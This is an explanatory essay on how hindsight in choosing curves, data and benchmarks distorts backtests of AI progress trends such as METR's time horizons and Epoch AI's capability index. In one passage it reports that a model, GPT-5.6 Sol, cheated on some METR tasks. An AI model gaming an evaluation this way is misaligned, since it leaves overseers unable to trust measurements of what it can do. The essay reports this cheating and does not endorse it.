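# How Hindsight in Model Choice Distorts Backtests of AI Trends

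## What a backtest of an AI trend is and how hindsight gets in

Researchers often track progress in artificial intelligence with a trend line. They plot a measure of what AI models can do against each model's release date, fit a curve and extend it into the future. The measure may be the score on a benchmark (a standard test given to AI models), an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks that a model can finish. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the speed of AI progress underlies today's large bets and policy discussions on AI infrastructure, so it matters whether such curves forecast well.

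The sure way to test a forecasting method is to publish a forecast, wait for the outcomes and score it. This is real-time evaluation, and it can take years. A backtest is quicker. The analyst hides the later part of the record, fits a curve to the earlier part and scores the forecast on the hidden part. Economists call this a pseudo-out-of-sample test, "pseudo" because the analyst has the later data all along. If knowledge of those data influenced the choice of curve, or of which tests and models to include, the method will look more accurate than it would have been for someone forecasting at the earlier date.

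### A backtest by hand

On an invented benchmark, the best model of each year scored 10, 12, 13, 15, 19, 24, 28 and 33. An analyst wants to know how well a straight line predicts next year's score.

The analyst first pretends it is the end of year 5. That date is the forecast origin, and the fit may use only data up to it. The least-squares line through the scores 10, 12, 13, 15 and 19 passes through 13.8 in year 3 and rises by 2.1 a year, so it gives 13.8 + 3 × 2.1 = 20.1 for year 6. The true score was 24, so the forecast was 3.9 too low. The analyst then moves the origin to year 6, refits the line on six scores and gets 24.8 for year 7, against a true score of 28. With the origin at year 7 and seven scores, the forecast for year 8 is 29.3, against a true score of 33. The three errors average 3.6.

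This is an expanding-window backtest, since the fitting data grow by one observation at each step. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, call it the recursive scheme. Other designs refit on a fixed number of recent observations or fit only once. Moving the origin is safer than splitting the data once, because with a single split, one outlier or level shift can make a poor model beat a better one (Svetunkov 2025, *Rolling Origin*).

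Then the analyst looks at the plot and sees that all three forecasts were too low. The last three scores lie on a steeper line, which seems to have begun around year 4, and there is a possible explanation (perhaps a new training method arrived that year). So the analyst drops years 1 to 3 and runs the same backtest again.

| Forecast origin | Year forecast | True score | Line from year 1 | Miss | Line from year 4 | Miss |
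|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 6 | 24 | 20.1 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| Year 6 | Year 7 | 28 | 24.8 | 3.2 | 28.3 | 0.3 |
| Year 7 | Year 8 | 33 | 29.3 | 3.7 | 32.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | | 3.6 | | 0.6 |

Starting in year 4 cuts the error to a sixth of what it was, and every fit still uses only earlier data. The line that forecasts year 6, for example, uses only the scores from years 4 and 5. But a forecaster at the end of year 5 would have had five scores and no reason to discard the first three, because the reason for starting in year 4 comes from the scores in years 6 to 8.

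The later start may still forecast year 9 better (it gives 37.3, against 34.1 from the whole series), because choosing a curve in hindsight does not make it wrong. But hindsight does make 0.6 useless as an estimate of how far off the next forecast will be.

### Parameters and specification

The expanding window keeps later data out of the line's parameters (its slope and intercept), but not out of the specification, which is everything the analyst chooses before fitting: the curve, the series, the models included, the start date, the version of the data and the measure of error. A hindsight choice is a specification choice made with knowledge of the held-out data, whether or not the analyst realizes it.

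The textbook definition leaves this door open. Clark and McCracken take a record of $T$ observations, reserve the first $R$ for the initial fit, and average the squared errors over the $P = T - R$ forecast origins that remain:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=R}^{T-1}(y_{t+1}-\hat{y}_{t+1})^2$$

Here $y_{t+1}$ is the true value and $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ the forecast. (In the example, $T$ is 8, $R$ is 5 and $P$ is 3, and the average uses plain misses instead of squared ones.) This average is meant to approximate the expected error of the forecast made today, at $T$. To compute it, the analyst pretends to have forecast at each earlier origin with "the same methodology you propose to use at forecast origin T". This is harmless if the analyst settled on the methodology before the record began. But an analyst who arrived at it by studying the record up to $T$ is applying it at dates when nobody would have thought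 of it.

The window gives quite a lot of protection against blind searching. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, simulated an analyst who hunts for predictors of a variable when all the candidates are pure noise. When the analyst scored each model on the same data used to fit it, the chance of finding a "significant" model rose from 5% to more than 70% as the pool of candidates grew to 25. When the analyst scored models with four predictors on fresh data, the chance reached 5% only after 4,845 models. Hansen and Timmermann conclude that tests on fresh data are harder to trick but "no panacea".

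Their simulated analyst could only try noise at random. Looking at the plot is a far more efficient search, so the analyst in the example needed only one change of start year. An analyst can also choose where the hidden part begins to get a flattering result. Hansen and Timmermann cite their earlier finding that, in simple linear regressions, picking the most flattering split can more than quadruple a 5% false-alarm rate, and Clark and McCracken find the literature "largely silent" on where the split should go. In finance, where backtests guide the choice of investment strategies, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017) judge the ordinary hold-out method unreliable for this purpose in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*.

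### How the AI series are made

The best-known AI trend comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It tracks the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, and each point on the paper's plot comes from a chain of estimates.

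To measure how long tasks take people, Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, ranging from picking out the file most likely to contain a password (seconds) to speeding up a trading program (about eight hours). They then collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 21 tasks without a usable timing, they used a researcher's estimate.

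Next the AI models try. Each model makes about eight attempts at each task, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model separately, Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $h$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, a model with a $\beta$ of 1 and an $h$ of one hour succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon in the 2025 paper, was close to this pattern, with horizons of 59 minutes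 at 50% reliability and about 15 minutes at 80%.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line through the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the horizon's doubling time. For 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, they found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

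METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the enlarged data, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points onto an exponential. The estimates do, however, depend on METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that assumption, they found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

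A backtest that takes METR's time horizons as raw data uses both the measure and METR's formula for it at every forecast origin, including any that predate their publication. A forecaster in 2021 could not have extrapolated time horizons, because METR published the first ones in March 2025 and calculated those of older models, such as GPT-2, years after the models' release.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, does a similar job with existing benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A statistical fit gives each AI model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

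Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) runs an expanding-window backtest on both series. The analysts started with at least four or five data points, fitted eight curves, scored each on the later data, added one observation and repeated. They chose their main measure, the error within six months of the origin, in advance, so hindsight could not influence that part of the specification. Their broad conclusions also held across all four ways they prepared the data. However, they chose the eight curves in 2026, when they already knew how the trends had developed in 2024 and 2025.

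### Why AI trends are exposed

Nobody can rerun the years since 2019 to check a backtest for hindsight, the way a laboratory scientist can repeat an experiment. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, uses the term data snooping for choosing and testing a model on the same data, and considers it practically unavoidable with time series, for which there is typically "only a single history".

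The AI history is also short. Clark and McCracken illustrate their methods with economic data from 1958 to 2004, whereas METR's first trend line had 13 models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially? (2026)*, a critique of that trend, counts 15 models labelled state of the art. With so few points, leaving out one model or moving the start by a year can change which curve performs best.

Anyone who fits a curve to these data in 2026 also knows that reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in 2024 and that scores in mathematics and programming then rose faster. An analyst who truncates the data at the end of 2023 still knows this.

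Hindsight can get in even when no one cheats or tries many curves and reports the best. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a single analysis is enough. They write a test as $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the decisions about coding, exclusions and comparisons. If the researcher fixes $\phi$ beforehand, the usual statistics hold. Fishing means computing the test under many versions of $\phi$ and reporting the best. They think researchers mostly compute $T(y;\phi(y))$ instead: one test, chosen in light of the data, where other data would have led to a different but equally reasonable test. Researchers accused of fishing reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis, but the problem remains because they would have run a different one had the data come out differently.

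Gelman and Loken give the example of a psychologist who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would seem to be what the theory predicted, perhaps because men are more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context.

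The argument concerns significance tests, but it also applies to backtest errors, which are likewise computed from data under a set of decisions. In the invented series, suppose the analyst had plotted all eight scores first, seen the bend, and run only the backtest that starts in year 4, getting an average miss of 0.6. If the last three scores had instead been 20, 22 and 24, there would have been no bend, the analyst would have kept the whole series, and the average miss would have been 0.1. The two records are identical through year 5, so a forecaster at that date would have had to use the same starting year for both. Starting in year 1 gives average misses of 3.6 in the first record and 0.1 in the second, while starting in year 4 gives 0.6 and 1.5, so the analyst who looks at all the scores first gets the smaller miss in both cases.

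METR's work includes a choice of this sort. Kwa and colleagues' early trend covered nine models released in 2023 and 2024 and had very wide error bars. They responded by writing 66 very short tasks, on which they could also measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, and so extended the trend back to 2019. This was sensible, and they wrote the tasks before seeing any AI attempt them. But they wrote them because of how the first trend looked, and might not have done so if its error bars had been narrower.

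Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter little when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Forking paths therefore don't threaten the finding that AI has progressed since 2019, because no reasonable specification would turn that rise into a decline. But backtests usually address finer questions, such as whether growth is exponential or faster, using only a dozen or two noisy data points.

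Hindsight can enter a backtest through the data, if the figures have changed since the forecast origin. METR corrected a mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, so its current file, even cut off at 2025, contains numbers that no forecaster had in 2025 (statisticians call such successive versions data vintages). Hindsight can also enter through the choice of which models and years to count, as it did when the invented series began in year 4. It can enter through the choice of benchmarks, because analysts now know which tests kept separating strong models from weak ones and which soon saturated. Finally, it can enter through the choice of curve. In the forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit METR's data equally well but diverge sharply over the future, so the choice among them is largely up to the analyst.

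## Choosing the curve after seeing the data

The choice of curve determines what a trend predicts beyond the data, but the data constrain this choice less than they constrain any other part of the specification. An analyst who has seen all the data can nearly always find a curve that would have forecast the later years well.

### What the rival curves imply

Let $h$ be the time horizon of the best AI model at time $t$, and let $y = \ln h$. The doubling time at any moment is $\ln 2$ divided by the slope of $y$, so if $y$ curves upwards, the doubling time shrinks and growth is superexponential. Epoch AI fitted the first eight curves below. The sigmoid comes from a critique of METR's trend and describes $h$ rather than $y$.

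| Curve | Formula | Free parameters | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bt$ | 2 | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, one for the rest | 4 | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A straight line that may change slope once | 2 or 4 | Constant, then a different constant |
| Log-augmented line | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | 3 | Shrinks, ever more slowly |
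| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | 3 | Shrinks but never reaches zero |
| Power law | $y = a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | 4 | Shrinks but never reaches zero |
| Exponential in $y$ | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | 3 | Halves at regular intervals |
| Hyperbola | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | 3 | Reaches zero at $t_0$, when the horizon becomes infinite |
| Sigmoid | $h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$ | 3 | Lengthens without limit as $h$ nears its ceiling $\gamma$ |

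METR uses "exponential trend" for the straight line in the first row, whereas Epoch AI uses "exponential" for a curve whose logarithm itself grows exponentially.

It is hard to tell these curves apart with a short backtest, because they differ mostly in the distant future. For example, two curves might both start at a horizon of 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the first keeps that doubling time while each doubling on the second takes 10% less time than the one before. After six months the horizons are 37.8 and 38.5 minutes, a gap of 2%. After two years they are 10 and 38 hours, and after three years they are 64 hours and nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The second curve reaches infinity at 45 months, because its doubling times of 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on add up to $4.5/0.1 = 45$ months.

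### Epoch AI's reasoning split

In Epoch AI's April 2026 backtest, the reasoning split had the lowest root mean square error of any curve on three of the four measures of capability, including METR's time horizons and the ECI. Reasoning models jumped ahead of the others and then improved two to three times as fast.

OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. Epoch AI's windows begin earlier, in January 2024 for METR's horizons and in June 2024 for the ECI. Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* lists METR's frontier models, which gives an idea of the data an analyst would have had at each origin.

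| Forecast origin | Frontier models so far | Reasoning models among them | What the split can fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 5 | 0 | One line |
| May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 6 | 0 | One line |
| June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 7 | 0 | One line |
| September 2024 (o1-preview) | 8 | 1 | One line and a single point |
| October 2024 (new Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 9 | 1 | One line and a single point |
| December 2024 (o1) | 10 | 2 | Two lines, the second through two points 12 weeks apart |

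Epoch AI used METR's newer figures, so its count may differ slightly, but no version of the data contains a reasoning model before September 2024.

So the split has no second line at the first five origins, and Epoch AI does not explain what the split forecasts there. If the analysts used the single line until a second became possible, the split ties with the straight line at those origins, which is fair. If they scored the split only from the point where both lines exist, it skipped the months around o1-preview, when the other curves were scored on a jump that nobody could have predicted. They might also have left out any hidden model whose group had no line yet, which would have given the split the same advantage.

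Some hindsight remains even after December 2024. To forecast a hidden model using the split, a forecaster has to know whether it will be a reasoning model, because that determines which line to use. The next frontier model after o1-preview was a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which counts as a non-reasoning model. A forecaster in September 2024 could not have known that, but an analyst in 2026 can look up the type of every hidden model.

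In January 2024, an analyst could have specified all the smooth curves, which are stock formulas, and the piecewise line, but not the reasoning split. The nearest thing would have been a rule such as "start a new line whenever a new kind of model appears", which requires someone to decide what counts as a new kind. GPT-4o, which handled speech and images as well as text, would have been a reasonable candidate in May 2024. Analysts now single out reasoning models because scores rose faster after they appeared, but the label is loose. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months developers used more computing power for answering, did more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and had models write out their reasoning.

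Hindsight may also have shaped the list of candidates. None of the eight curves levels off, and Epoch AI constrained the quadratic and the log-augmented line so that they cannot slow down. These choices are natural for an analyst in 2026 who asks whether progress has accelerated, but they would have looked odd in the spring of 2024. METR's current figures put the time horizons of the March 2023 GPT-4, the November 2023 GPT-4 and the March 2024 Claude 3 Opus all at about four minutes. After a year with so little growth, an analyst would have wanted a curve with a plateau among the candidates.

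Still, Epoch AI's design kept out a good deal of hindsight. The analysts fixed the six-month scoring period beforehand and kept the plain straight line among the models they compared. They also reported that several other accelerating curves did well on each measure, and concluded that they could not pin down a growth rate. The piecewise line is a useful check on the split because it uses only the data up to each origin to decide whether a break has occurred, with no knowledge of o1. The difference between its error and the split's roughly measures what the reasoning label adds. Epoch AI's broader finding that progress sped up doesn't depend on the label, since it concerns the shape of the record and not what anyone could have foreseen.

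### Searching for the break

To decide whether a break has occurred, Epoch AI's piecewise fit uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a curve for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, RSS the sum of squared errors and $k$ the number of parameters, and a lower BIC is better. A break adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 15 models, a broken line must cut the squared error by about 30% to beat a straight one. With five models it must cut the error by 47%, but that is still a weak test because a broken line has four free parameters and can pass close to almost any five points.

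Analysts have reached different conclusions about a break in METR's trend depending on when they looked. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues kept a single line. When they excluded their very short tasks and used only data from 2023 to 2025, the growth rate was within 11% of the rate for the whole period from 2019. They noted, though, that growth might have sped up in 2024, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025. That figure was based on few models, and they thought that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. After METR revised its figures in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, shortening the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.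 In another refit of METR's data, a student used a computer search to find the date of the break, which came out as early 2024. When the student combined the broken line with other curves to get the best predictions, it received 64% of the weight. The student considered this only a slight preference, because the broken and straight lines fit almost equally well.

A break in early 2024 comes months before o1-preview, so if the date is right, reasoning models did not cause it. But the date may well be wrong, because the list above has only two frontier models between January and September 2024, too few to tell a bend in spring from one in autumn.

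Part of the bend may come from the measuring scale, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Frontier models crossed that range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes in February 2025. Models whose underlying ability improved at a steady rate would move through that range quickly and then seem to slow down. The scale can't explain all of the bend, because Epoch AI also found acceleration on the ECI, which doesn't use human times. Errors in the human times could bend the curve too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR treats those times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But the check could not cover the possibility that stronger programmers had timed the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

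By November 2026 analysts were discussing a newer break. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic have advanced at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. This break falls in the middle of the single straight line that Epoch AI's split draws through all reasoning models since September 2024. Analysts again have a choice about the break's exact form. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with other trend lines and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also matched the data quite well.

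### Four curves with the same fit

The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is perhaps the clearest demonstration of how little the data settle the choice of curve. It fits one statistical model to all the task results, in which each AI model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and lets ability grow over time in four ways: along a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. (Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line again means exponential growth of the horizon.) The four versions differ by at most about six points on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, which the post treats as a tie, but their forecasts are far apart.

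| Curve | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None |

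The tie is partly due to how accuracy is measured. Each observation is left out in turn and predicted from all the others, so nearly every prediction can use results from AI models released both before and after the one being predicted. This tests interpolation, and a curve that interpolates very well can still extrapolate badly.

The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and uses the data to narrow it. The data hardly changed the author's prior for the date of infinity, so anyone who fits such a curve to these data gets back roughly the date they assumed. The power law can describe growth faster or slower than exponential, and the fit gave no support to slower growth. The author concludes that the choice among the other shapes depends on the priors ("Your priors rule here").

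Newer measurements have not settled which curve fits best. The latest AI model in the author's main analysis was GPT-5.2. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next big result, a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, that interval covers nearly 16 months of progress, so all the curves in the table pass through it. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models neared the limit of its tasks, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released later, cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's three results for it: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours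 if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of them robust.

### A ceiling and a singularity

Two analysts who fitted other curves to METR's data reached much more definite conclusions, in opposite directions. Each compared their curve with the exponential in a way that favored their own.

Ge and colleagues published theirs in February 2026. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of METR's 15 frontier models up to November 2025 and found its inflection, the point where growth starts to slow, on June 6, 2025. On their account METR's trend had already passed its steepest part. They measured fit by the mean squared error in minutes, on the same data they had used for fitting:

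| Curve | Mean squared error (minutes²) |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |

METR fits its line to logarithms, so being off by a factor of two counts equally for short and long horizons. When the error is measured in raw minutes, the longest horizons almost entirely determine the fit. A curve that puts GPT-4 at eight minutes instead of four adds 16 to the sum of squares, while a curve that is only 20% off for GPT-5, at 137 minutes, adds about 750. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimize this squared error in minutes, but METR did not choose its line that way. The sigmoid also has one more parameter than the line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves optimize different things and aren't directly comparable, and they offer the sigmoid to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast.

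A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection, and this one's inflection is in June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for the models on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Since the curve misses the data by only about five minutes on average, its ceiling must be roughly three to four hours. But METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, on December 19, 2025, nearly seven weeks before the date on the preprint. Claude Opus 4.6 followed on February 20, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

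Ge and colleagues' second model has fared better. It multiplies a sigmoid for an AI model's base ability by one for reasoning, and puts the inflections in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection and then flattens. Under this model, growth stays exponential only if developers keep finding breakthroughs as large as reasoning. This is a coherent account of how growth could end, but the dates are hard to estimate from the data. METR rejects logistic fits because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. METR had seen no flattening by November 2026, when its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's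 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially, although models did worse on work that needs judgment.

The singularity came from a forum post in 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5. The analyst borrowed a formula that physicists use for quantities that shoot up to infinity at a critical date $t_s$:

$$h = \frac{C}{(t_s - t)^q}$$

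With $q = 1$, the ordinary hyperbola, the post's fit had a third of the exponential's squared error, and the horizon became infinite on November 6, 2025. The date moved to May 6, 2026 with $q = 2$ and to November 15, 2026 with $q = 3$. The analyst thought larger values of $q$ were implausible.

A reader then found that the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and had compared the errors on the raw scale. When the reader fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential's total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with $q = 2$. The analyst accepted the correction.

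One detail of the original post should have been a warning. The error kept falling as $q$ rose, all the way to 40. If the critical date moves back in step with $q$, the formula turns into an exponential:

$$\left(1 - \frac{t}{q\tau}\right)^{-q} \longrightarrow e^{t/\tau} \quad \text{as } q \to \infty$$

In the post, each extra unit of $q$ did push the critical date back by about half a year, which is roughly how long the reader's exponential takes to grow by a factor of $e$. The fit was improving because the hyperbola was approaching the exponential it was supposed to beat. All three critical dates have now passed, and the models METR tests still fail at long tasks.

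### Does a reason given beforehand protect a curve?

Someone accused of picking a curve with hindsight can answer that there were good reasons for it regardless of the data. The longest argument over that answer concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, in which AI outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027. One of the models behind its dates extends METR's horizon at 80% reliability, and gives roughly equal weight to an exponential curve and a superexponential one. The superexponential one is the example from the start of this section, with a horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling of 4.5 months and each doubling 10% shorter than the last. Written as a formula, it is

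$$h(t) = h_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $T_0$ is the first doubling time and $\alpha$ the 10% reduction. The exponent works out at about $-6.6$. This makes the curve a relative of the 2025 singularity, with $q = 6.6$.

A computational physicist who went through the forecasters' code objected to the curve on several grounds. The date when the horizon becomes infinite, $T_0/\alpha$, does not depend on the starting horizon, so a model that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that began with 15 minutes. The physicist also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. They fit almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The physicist found the written reasons for the curve weak. One of them, the shrinking delay between training and releasing a model,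 would if anything imply slower growth, and the forecasters agreed to remove it. A recent speed-up in METR's trend could equally be a temporary bump or a new, faster exponential.

The forecasters replied that the recent speed-up was weak evidence, but that they had never relied on it much and their argument was conceptual. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would succeed at ten-year tasks and at hundred-year tasks, so its horizon would be infinite. If such an AI arrives at some finite date, the horizon has to become infinite by then, and an exponential never reaches infinity in finite time. They added that long projects draw on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so progress in those skills should help with all long tasks. As for the 15 nanoseconds, they would tie the doubling time to the horizon rather than the calendar, so that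 a weaker starting model would also begin with slower doublings.

The physicist doubted that an infinite horizon was the right idea. METR grades an AI on its absolute success rate, and as long as that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite. The forecasters had conceded this possibility in their original write-up. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a superhuman AI's success rate would ever drop below 80%, which evidence from existing AIs can't settle.

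Even if the forecasters are right about infinite horizons, their curve could still be a product of hindsight. Gelman and Loken's test is whether they would have drawn the same curve if the data had come out differently. The argument from infinite horizons would have been the same, since it doesn't use any of METR's data, and one of the forecasters was already making it in a comment on METR's first paper. But the argument is equally consistent with a horizon that grows exponentially until 2035 and then shoots upwards. The forecasters had to get the timing and rate of acceleration from somewhere else, and for these they relied partly on the data. In later work they settled on a model in which each doubling is a median of 8% shorter than the last, instead of 10%, partly because a much larger reduction would have fitted the past badly. METR (2026) took a similar view in a January note. It accepted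 that there was a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but pointed out that the forecasters' model is highly sensitive to the strength of the effect, and that there is little data on this.

One of the forecasters tried to keep hindsight out of the parameters. He wrote down how hard he expected each doubling to be at various horizons, without looking at what his estimates would imply for the formula. By his estimates, the formula accelerated too quickly at short horizons compared with long ones. The forecasters looked for a better function that was about as simple, found none and kept the old one. They regard his intuitions as weak evidence, but comparing a curve with estimates made this way is a much better check than a good fit to data that its designer has already seen.

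The reasons given for the other curves are even less useful for choosing a curve before seeing the data. Epoch AI used the arrival of reasoning models to justify a second, faster straight line, while Ge and colleagues used it to justify a sigmoid that is close to flattening. *METR Time Horizons* uses a shift to reinforcement learning to explain both why growth sped up and why it will soon slow down. A reason that can support a faster line, a plateau and a temporary burst is no basis for choosing among them in advance. And if METR's trend had continued unchanged through 2025, it is hard to see why anyone would have separated reasoning models from the others.

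A published curve is a real forecast for everything measured afterwards, even if it was chosen to fit earlier data. *AI 2027*'s superexponential seemed to fail within months, but the GPT-5 result behind that impression doesn't help distinguish it from a plain exponential. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025. Run from April 2025 with the forecasters' median values, the superexponential formula gives about 28 minutes for August, and so does a plain exponential with the same starting point. The forecast seemed too high because, as a reader of tdo's post pointed out, the line on *AI 2027*'s graph reached four hours by the end of the year. The forecasters had drawn that line separately from their model, and they later found a bug in it.

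More recent evidence is just as hard to use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots the horizons inside the two companies by factors of 111 and 114. The gap might reflect the kind of work more than the shape of the curve, because the company figures come from messy everyday research and METR's come from tidy tasks that a computer can score. Mowshowitz, by contrast, reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as putting progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

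## Choosing which benchmarks stand for AI progress

Analysts choose a measure of progress before they choose a curve, and by then other people have often narrowed the options. Researchers plot many measures of AI ability against time. Some follow a clean line, some are erratic, and some end early because models reach the top score. People share the clean ones, and forecasters and journalists reuse them. An analyst who later wants to test trend extrapolation picks a well-known series, which became well known partly because a trend fitted it.

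Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing screenshots of the graph, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

### Straight by luck

In a hypothetical set of 64 benchmarks, a separate coin toss for each one decides every year whether its best score rises by 2 points or 6. After six years, each of the 64 possible sequences of tosses has occurred on one benchmark. An analyst forecasts each year's gain as the average of the gains so far, which extends a straight line from the first score through the latest one. The forecast always lies between 2 and 6 points, so its two possible errors add up to 4 points and average 2. No other forecast could do better on average, because past gains don't predict the next toss.

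Scores on two of the 64 benchmarks rise in a straight line, one by 6 every year and the other by 2. Suppose only those two become famous.

| Series tested | Average miss in the backtest (years 4 to 6) | Average miss in year 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 benchmarks | 2 | 2 |
| The two straight ones | 0 | 2 |

The analyst who backtests the famous pair uses only earlier data at each forecast origin and tries only one curve, so the error of zero comes entirely from the choice of series.

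A benchmark record that follows a straight line may have a steady cause, such as growing spending on computing power, and then the line may well continue. But a backtest on a series chosen for its straightness gives an error of zero whether the line came from a steady cause or from luck, so it can't distinguish the two.

The analyst can also make a series straighter by changing its scale, as a logarithmic axis does for exponential growth. Any series that keeps rising is straight on some scale, so a straight line means little unless there is an independent reason to use that scale.

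### How METR came to measure time

Human working time gives easy and hard benchmarks a common unit, because researchers can time people on almost any task. David Rein, a co-author of METR's paper, explains the choice in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025. Researchers used to compare the easy benchmarks of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 by intuition, and METR wanted to plot both on a single vertical axis.

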